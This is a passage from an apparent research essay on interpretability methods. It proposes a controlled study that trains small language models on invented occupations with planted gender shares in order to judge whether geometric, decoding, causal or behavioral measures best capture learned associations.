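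A profile should also state the assumptions behind each entry. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, ask researchers to say whether a claim is causal, list what it assumes, test at least one assumption, and explain what follows if it fails. They found no section devoted to such assumptions in the ten papers they selected. They report the same for a larger set of 30 papers, but the coders of that set saw only abstracts and publication details and could easily have missed such a section.

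On present evidence, the profile is the most defensible default. But if a claim is specifically about use, such as "the model relies on the occupation to choose the pronoun", the causal effect should take precedence, provided the intervention passes the checks above. A cosine of zero is not a reason to reject such a claim.

### A study that could decide between these views

The cases so far lack a known association against which to compare the measures. A researcher could create one by training small language models from scratch on text about invented occupations. For each occupation, she would choose at random what share of its workers are women, from 10% to 90%. In half of the models she would reverse the shares, so that an accidental feature of a job title could not be mistaken for an association. She could then see whether changing the association in the text changes each score. The chosen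 share is also an imperfect standard, because a model may fail to learn it.

Each unit would be a pair of an occupation and an attribute. Correlations of 0.5 and 0.3 from separate samples of 84 independent units would differ by only 1.5 standard errors, but with 400 units they would differ by about 3.4, so 400 invented occupations would be a sensible minimum. Twenty random seeds would show how much the results vary between training runs. Besides gender, the study should include age, with its own planted shares, and an attribute with no planted link, such as whether a person is left-handed.

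Because the planted shares alone might raise all three measures together, the researcher would exclude gendered words from the training loss for half of the occupations. The model's input would still describe most of these workers as women, but training would never directly reward the model for predicting their gender. If these occupations affect its pronouns less, they would show which measures track co-occurrence and which track the model's use of the association.

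She would measure each construct in at least two ways, each with its own sample of sentences:

- Geometry: the cosine of differences of means, and the same cosine after whitening.
- Decoding: a difference-of-means probe and a logistic regression probe, both trained on balanced texts and tested on new occupations.
- Causal effect: steering with the occupation's direction, and swapping a subspace between two occupations, with a linear map trained on other occupations.
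- Behavior: pronouns in new kinds of text, and coreference.

The controls would include models with random weights, shuffled labels, and the directions of other occupations, scaled to the same length. For removals, random controls should delete the same share of the activation. After each intervention, the researcher should use a new probe to check what is left and record how far the activation has moved from its normal range. Guerner and colleagues offer four checks for the subspaces: the rest of the activation should carry no information about the concept (erasure), the subspace should carry all of it (encapsulation), removing the subspace should preserve other information (stability), and the subspace should hold nothing else (containment).

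Before collecting the data, the researcher should fix which results would count against each view:

| View | Results that would count against it |
|---|---|
| The causal effect is the standard | Steering and swapping pass the checks but agree no better with each other than with the cosine, or they track the planted shares worse than other measures do |
| The cosine is the standard | It varies widely between seeds while the planted shares and the pronouns stay the same |
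| Decodability is the standard | It stays high for occupations whose gendered words were excluded from the loss, while their effect on pronouns disappears |
| Behavior on new texts is the standard | Pronouns and coreference rank the occupations differently |
| The measures form a profile | After correction for noise, measures of different constructs correlate as strongly as measures of the same one |

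A result from small models might not hold for large ones. The researcher could test this by training an open pretrained model further on the same invented occupations. Such a model already has associations with real occupations, so she could also check whether the measures that best recover the planted shares agree about "nurse".
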